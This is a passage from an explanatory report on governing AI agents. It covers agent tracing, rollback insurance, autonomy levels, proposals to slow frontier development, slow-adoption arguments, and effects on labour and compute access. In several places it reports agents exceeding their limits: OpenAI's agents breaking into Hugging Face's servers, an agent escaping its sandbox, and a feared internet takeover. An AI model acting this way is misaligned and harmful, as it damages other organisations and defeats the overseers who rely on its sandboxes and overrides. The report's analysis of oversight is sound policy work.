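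Methods for tracing AI agents are more advanced than methods for repairing the harm they cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the most agreement on identity credentials for agents and calls the tools for detecting and remedying harm less mature. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) presents a way to trace unregistered agents. An investigator puts distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company that provides the agent searches its records for that text. Detection was nearly perfect when the owner was not trying to hide, and a sturdier kind of canary also survived paraphrasing. The method does not work if the owner runs an open model at home, because no provider has records to search.

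Chan and colleagues concede that dishonest owners can stay outside any such system and that honest ones may become careless. Identifiers and certificates help only if many others recognize them, and certificates can mislead. For example, a company then called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and one study found the certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Being able to undo an agent's actions easily also gives its owner less reason to watch it.

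They answer the first problem by saying that oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if few companies adopt them, and that large platforms can require identification. For the second, they suggest insurance in which owners pay part of each loss. For example, an agent that makes 2,000 purchases a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, at $100 a mistake, loses $200 a year. If full refunds led its owner to stop checking and mistakes tripled, other customers would have to cover $600. With a $50 deductible per mistake, the owner would pay half of that and have a reason to check again.

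Shops may still resist reversals, because they can't plan their stock if agents' orders are often cancelled. Governments could then require shops to accept them, much as US law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments. A rollback can't undo a physical injury, though, so the only remedy is to compensate the injured person.

### Stopping short of full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli, 2025) argues against full autonomy and distinguishes five levels of autonomy by how much the model decides. All four worked at Hugging Face when they published it, 17 months before agents broke into the company's servers.

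| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which path the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

Up to the fourth level, developers write all the functions an agent can use, so they can leave out one that sends files to strangers. At the fifth level, the model can write the missing function itself. Individually safe steps can also combine into something harmful, as OpenAI later saw with its long-running model.

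Mitchell and colleagues examined how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency. They conclude that the risks grow for nine of these values, while for the other five, including efficiency and equity, autonomy brings both new risks and new benefits. They drew on product descriptions and earlier research and did not measure harm, so their review supports the claim that risks generally rise with autonomy but can't show by how much.

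Critics can object that it is hard to distinguish fully autonomous agents from others. By the paper's table, the agents that rewrote Bun were already fully autonomous, since they wrote and ran code all day. Elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a coding agent is acceptable as long as its sandbox contains it. OpenAI believed that its sandboxes would contain its agents, so a developer may learn that an agent is fully autonomous only after it has escaped.

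Supporters of full autonomy also argue that artificial general intelligence, which they expect to be fully autonomous, could help end hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system, and see no clear benefit in giving that control up. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

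That example involves trained staff with a second source of information. A user who clicks through approval prompts has neither the training nor the second source, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. The paper's other recommendations, a reliable override and tests to confirm that an agent can't exceed its limits, would therefore help more than additional prompts.

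### Slowing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). It did not call for an immediate pause.

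Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must slow down now because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared, by his own estimate, that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the danger.

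In his three-step plan, companies admit outside evaluators, democratic countries and their companies agree on standards and a pace, and governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it.

By mid-October, six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticize publicly. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Faculty, have less access.

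These embedded evaluators, as Amodei calls them, resemble the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, except that Anthropic chooses its own. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires them to hold no shares in the company and be financially independent of it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a company of this kind and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. METR's investigation of the July attack supports his view, because METR's staff had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

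A company that slows down alone may simply lose to its rivals, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose that breaking an agreement would earn a company an extra g, that evaluators would notice with probability q, and that the penalty would be F. Keeping the agreement pays only if

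qF > g

If a violation would gain $1 billion and has an even chance of being detected, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion to deter it. Embedded evaluators make detection more likely, but if the agreement is voluntary, the penalty is little more than embarrassment.

President Trump applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that strict rules would slow American progress and could let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei replies that the United States can take more care if it protects its lead by other means. He would block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres and guard the models against theft. His plan works only if these controls are effective and the lead is as large as he thinks.

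On 30 November he proposed legislation that would raise the penalty. Amodei (2026) lists five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a pace tied to progress in safety. The last would let authorities block the training or use of a model whose abilities had advanced faster than its safeguards. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

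If a company produced a new generation of its model every 120 days and had to stop all work on the next one while it waited, a 14-day wait would slow it by about 10 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 33 to 43 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because companies could keep working with the older model in the meantime.

Anthropic also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR's staff could in principle check such dates. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that audits and risk reports will do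 much to constrain a company that wants to get around them.

Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes companies can build AI safely. Slowing frontier AI development would change little about Muse or Dots, which could keep running on existing models.

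### Expecting slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is more time. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that society will absorb AI much as it absorbed earlier inventions. They separate three stages, which Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting firms to use the tool everywhere is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because organizations have to change how they work. In slides of the same title, published by the World Bank, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

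*AI as Normal Technology* advises governments to improve resilience, which is the ability to absorb and repair harm, and to help useful AI spread. A summary of the paper lists the controls it favours, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and giving each system only the access it needs. The paper opposes keeping powerful AI in a few hands because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure. A later article, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that resilience should cover diffuse harms and that policymakers must react quickly to effects nobody can predict. It also says that calling AI "normal" was never meant to suggest that adapting to it would be easy.

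Narayanan said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Muse, an always-on agent, then gained 10 million accounts in six weeks. That doesn't show that it works well, because opening an account is easy. Muse still has trouble with phone calls and can't shop at Amazon. No independent test shows how often it or a Dot completes everyday tasks, so it is unclear whether his condition has been met.

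Codex adoption figures also fit both slow and fast diffusion. Fewer than 1 percent of OpenAI's active personal users used Codex in June, which fits slow diffusion. But weekly Codex users had grown fivefold in five months, and two more fivefold increases would turn 1 percent into 25 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect growth to slow once agents reach people whose employers have to reorganize before adopting them.

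The Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with their view, because it needed no diffusion. One company ran a test, and within days the agents were inside another company's servers. But the remedies were ordinary ones, such as monitoring and tighter access, which supports their view. Resilience is a reasonable policy while people can repair the damage agents do, but a poor one if a single failure could be as large as Amodei fears. Much of the disagreement is about whether a failure could be that large.

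### Who would act and who would pay

The proposals say more about goals than about costs or signs of failure. The table gives answers that fit each one's reasoning.

| Proposal | Concrete step | Who would pay | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared systems | Banks and marketplaces build ways to trace agents and to freeze and reverse their actions | Owners, through insurance, and shops, through cancelled orders | Victims still can't find an owner or recover their money, or mistakes rise once refunds are easy |
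| No full autonomy | Developers set limits that an agent's own code can't change, and test the override | Developers and users, who lose some unattended work | Agents keep getting past the limits |
| Slower frontier | Congress requires waiting periods and evaluators, with power to block a model | AI companies, through later sales, and people who would have benefited sooner | Evaluators learn of serious incidents from the press, or companies resume with the same faults |
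| Ordinary regulation | Regulators and employers extend audits, fail-safes and narrow permissions to agents | Taxpayers and the companies that use agents | Harm spreads faster than institutions can repair it |

Most of these steps are compatible. A bank could build a way to reverse transactions while Congress debated waiting periods. Chan's group would welcome the bank's work, as would Narayanan and Kapoor. The clearest conflict is over rules and export controls that keep the strongest models with a few companies, because they create the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

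### From asking to assigning

Agents also change what their users do. In an earlier study of ChatGPT, nearly half of the messages asked for information or advice, but Johnston and colleagues found that Codex users mostly hand over work, such as fixing a program or drafting a document. More than a quarter of Codex users use "skills", which are stored instructions for a recurring job.

With a chat assistant, a person asks how to do something and then does it. With an agent, the person describes the result, waits and checks what comes back. Suppose a job takes w hours by hand, describing it takes s hours and checking takes v, and the agent succeeds with probability q. If the person does the job after a failure, delegating saves time when

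s + v < qw

OpenAI estimates a success rate of 46 percent for its own tasks of two to four hours. At that rate, delegating a three-hour job saves time on average only if giving instructions and checking the result together take less than 83 minutes, assuming the check catches every failure.

The formula also suggests that experts gain most from delegation. Some work is worth delegating for an expert who can recognize a bad result in ten minutes, but not for a beginner. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Hitzig and others, who also conclude that delegation makes expertise in a field more valuable. But beginners usually become experts by doing the work that agents now take over.

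### What the job figures can show

Researchers have found effects on employment, but disagree about how large they are and what causes them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. The gap alone doesn't show that AI caused it, because many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and changes in remote work could affect the same young workers.

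Johnston and colleagues summarize two studies with other designs. In a field experiment by Dillon and others, some workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. They saved time, mainly on email, but there was little sign that their mix of tasks changed. Because the experiment compared workers with and without the tool, it is better evidence of cause, but it measured tasks rather than jobs. Chen and others studied job advertisements and found that demand and skill requirements fell in jobs prone to automation and rose in jobs where people work with AI. Advertisements show what employers want, which may differ from whom they hire or dismiss.

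Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much, thinks AI will likely displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. Spread evenly, that is about 1 percent of jobs a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary job turnover.

None of this evidence isolates the effects of background agents. The field experiment tested an office assistant, the other studies deal with AI in general, and Muse and Dots have existed only since September. A company could learn more by giving agents to some teams at random and chat assistants to the rest, then, over a year or two, comparing finished work, hiring and hours spent on checking.

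### Who gets agents if computation stays scarce

In August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. At that rate, a $20 monthly subscription would last 16 minutes of one eight-hour day. Subscribers usually need much less, but the comparison shows how uneven access could become if grid limits and local votes hold back new data centres. If 1 percent of people each used 1,000 times as much computation as each of the rest, they would use 91 percent of the total.

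Money explains only part of the difference in how much people use agents. Use varies even where the same model is available, so Johnston and colleagues argue that agents' abilities alone don't decide who uses them. They point to access to the right files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and procedures for reviewing results. Their comparison can't separate these factors from price, because OpenAI's workers pay nothing. Still, a cheap subscription alone would probably not lead a small firm to use agents as much as an AI laboratory does.

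People without agents may also lose out to people who have them. An agent that checks every five minutes for a cancelled doctor's appointment will usually get it before someone who calls at lunchtime. Chan and colleagues warn that when agents cooperate well, people less able to use them may end up worse off.

A shortage of computation could also make agents less safe, because monitors need computation too. Chan and colleagues expect weaker or cheaper monitors to catch less. A provider under pressure could cut spending on oversight, since customers are less likely to notice that than a slower agent. If it did so only on its cheaper plans, the people least able to recover financially from a mistake would be the most exposed to one.

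Cheaper models work against this. OpenAI attributes the lower price of a Dot to them, and simple jobs such as sorting email may soon cost very little. The newest models and the longest runs will probably remain expensive, and for now the companies decide how much computation each user gets.
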